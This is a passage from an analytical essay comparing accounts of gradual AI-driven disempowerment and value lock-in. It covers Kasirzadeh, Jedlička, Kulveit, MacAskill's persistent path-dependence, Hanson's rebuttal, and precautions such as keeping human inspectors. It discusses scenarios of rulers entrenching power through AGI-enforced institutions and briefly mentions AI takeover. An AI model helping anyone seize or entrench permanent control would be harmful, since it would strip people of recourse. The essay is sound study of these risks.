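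The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose account includes resistance and temporary recoveries. Citizens object to surveillance, for example, but governments respond with more surveillance. A better criticism is that resistance never succeeds in these accounts. Whether it could succeed depends on how much leverage people have. A writers' strike can stop a studio from making films only while the studio needs writers, so resistance may work much better early on than after AI has taken over most of the work.

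The closest thing to a reply is *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a comment on a different piece of writing. Kulveit rejects complete technological determinism because it denies that people can act together. Kulveit writes that humanity isn't well coordinated now but could become so, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. So Kulveit and Jedlička agree that people can change the outcome, and differ mostly on how likely people are to do so in time.

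Jedlička's examples don't settle this, since the textile workers lost. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that the gradual scenarios might play out for a long time before unrest interrupts them. Resistance therefore makes the third row of the table more plausible, but a revolt that became a war could just as easily raise the risk.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a formal model of how these forces might balance. In it, people learn beliefs from an AI that is also learning from them, and both sides treat echoes of their own opinions as new evidence. Suppose there are 100 people and one AI, and each side gives the other's reported beliefs a tenth of their full weight. An opinion that goes from the AI to the people and back is multiplied by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so it returns as strong as it left. The group never settles on the truth if the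 two sides trust each other more than this, because the echoes grow, but always does if they trust each other less, because the echoes fade. The paper includes the caveat that other forces pull people away from lock-in, and leaves open how strong they are.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how human skills change, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same AI available, people who start out capable and independent can stay that way, while people who start out dependent never recover. This is path dependence in the strict sense. In one set of simulations with very capable AI, human skills fall to about 0.10 without crises, but periodic crises keep them at about 0.35 or 0.60, depending on the crisis setting. This suggests that smaller, earlier power cuts might help prevent the collapse in Kasirzadeh's story, where a power cut destroys civilisation, because they would keep people in practice.

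### MacAskill's persistent path-dependence

Many people doubt that anything done today, apart from preventing extinction, could predictably improve the distant future. They expect other effects to fade, as those of most medieval quarrels have. MacAskill argues against this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). To count as persistently path dependent, an effect must have been easily avoidable, must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and must change how good that future is expected to be.

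Lock-in has a broader meaning here than it did for keyboards, where it meant that switching was too expensive. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of society is locked in when people can rule out most of the ways it might have turned out in the long run. This can happen without anyone being trapped, as when a dictator could give up power at any time but never will.

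Four developments could give people today, or soon after AGI, much more control over later centuries:

- **Institutions that AGI enforces.** A government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it authority over the police and the army, and store copies in several places. If later versions drifted from their original goals, the government could reload an old copy to check them.
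- **Immortality.** Rulers eventually die, and their successors often want something else. An uploaded or biologically immortal ruler would have no successors. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designed successors.** Parents can't choose their children's values, but people can choose the values of the AI they build, and might one day do the same for their children.
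- **Self-modification.** A fanatic could remove their own ability to doubt.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that advanced AI could let countries make promises or threats they could never withdraw, such as a commitment to retaliate after an attack.

Control over the future also requires protection from surprises. New technology has repeatedly upset existing powers, as gunpowder did to lords with castles. MacAskill expects this to end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people or their machines have made essentially every possible discovery. Very capable AI could also predict floods and diseases, warn leaders about their mistakes and prevent rebellions. The remaining threat would be other countries, and it would disappear if one power dominated the world or if defence became much easier than attack. For example, if nobody could conquer a well-defended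 star system, whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely.

A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, gives a simpler version. Changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in institutions and values, so if the former slow down after a period of rapid growth, the latter will too. This is plausible, but technology isn't the only cause. For example, Christianity took over the Roman Empire without any comparable change in how Romans farmed, travelled or fought.

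MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future could only be good or bad, and the odds were even today, a fall of a third would mean ending the century with the odds of a good future at either 79% or 21%, so the outcome would be only partly decided. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill also gives more than a 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years. People who think this probability is much too high have reason to expect less lock-in this century.

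### How long could a regime last?

Small yearly risks also add up for governments that want to rule forever. A regime with a 0.5% chance of losing power each year has a 99% chance of losing it within 1,000 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. Better policing or a longer-lived dictator probably wouldn't be enough. MacAskill's case depends on almost every source of disruption disappearing, which is why technological maturity is so important to his argument.

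A regime wouldn't need all this protection at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. For their power to be permanent, each period must also be safer than the last. If they had a 90% chance of surviving each period, they would have about a 17% chance of getting through the first 17 periods, which add up to 1.3 million years, but they would eventually fall. If the chance of failure instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

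The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make values so stable. His Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* responds to an earlier version of the argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson points out that companies, cities and nations can outlive any person but often change their values. Software can be copied perfectly, but it tends to stop working properly as everything around it changes. And an immortal ruler with fixed values would still have to defeat all its rivals. Hanson thinks an extremely fast intelligence explosion is the only scenario MacAskill offers that could produce such a victory, and he considers it unlikely.

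The later essay partly answers this, because a stored copy of an AGI can correct versions that have drifted, whereas a company can't consult a founder who has died. But somebody must decide when to consult the copy and what to ask it, and the copy will have to judge situations that its makers never imagined. Preserving a text doesn't guarantee that values stay the same, since Christians quoted the same Bible for and against slavery. An AGI that could explain what its makers meant would preserve their values better than a text could, if they had given it the right goals.

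A reader of MacAskill's summary asks what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. They might compete and evolve, in which case the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. Defence would have to be much easier than attack to prevent this, and nobody knows whether it would be. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep a variety of values alive. This resembles Jedlička's criticism, and it is partly fair as a criticism of the newer essay too, because MacAskill explains in detail how rulers could entrench themselves but says much less about how courts, federations or rival parties might stop them.

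These objections give reason to think permanent lock-in is less likely, but they do not rule it out. They are weaker against lock-in that lasts only a few thousand years, which would still affect far more people than are alive today.

MacAskill's argument also makes endpoints relevant to the study of paths. An early choice matters most if it leads to a state that people can't leave, or never will. If every state were easy to leave, people could correct a bad choice later, and its harm would be limited to the time before they did. Anyone who warns about an early decision therefore has to explain why people would stay where it led. But this kind of endpoint is a state of society, so describing it requires more than a description of an AI's abilities. For example, two societies could have equally capable AGI, and only one of them might have given it control of the army.

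### What to do early

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let AI do all its tax inspections. Kasirzadeh's account suggests that it should find out what else would fail if the AI system failed, and share the findings with regulators in other sectors so that someone notices when several small problems start to combine. Kasirzadeh also wants centralised control over the most advanced AI, to guard against decisive catastrophes.

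Gradual disempowerment raises the different concern of whether the government would still need its citizens' cooperation afterwards. A system that never made a mistake could satisfy Kasirzadeh's regulators and still make the government less dependent on its citizens. Jedlička's account suggests helping the people who lose out, for example by protecting some jobs or sharing the gains, before they have to choose between giving in and revolting.

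For MacAskill, the tax office would matter mainly if it helped a small group gain and keep power. He sees more urgency in decisions whose effects could last longest, such as who writes the first constitution that an AGI will enforce, or who may claim other star systems. He thinks these decisions could come up within decades, though they seem remote, and that leaders could start to entrench themselves well before then.

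The recommendations can conflict. Centralised control might stop a dangerous AI, but Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to prevent lock-in could also cause it. A network of separate regulators would be harder for one group to capture, but it might respond too slowly to a sudden threat.

A modest precaution that fits all these accounts is for the government to keep enough trained inspectors to take the work back, and to let the new law expire after five years unless parliament renews it. This would cost some money in wages, but it would also give people regular practice and a regular chance to object. Some laws, though, shouldn't have expiry dates. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* describes lock-in as frightening by default, but says it could be good to lock in some things, such as protections for human rights. Those protections would be less secure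 if parliament made every law equally easy to undo.
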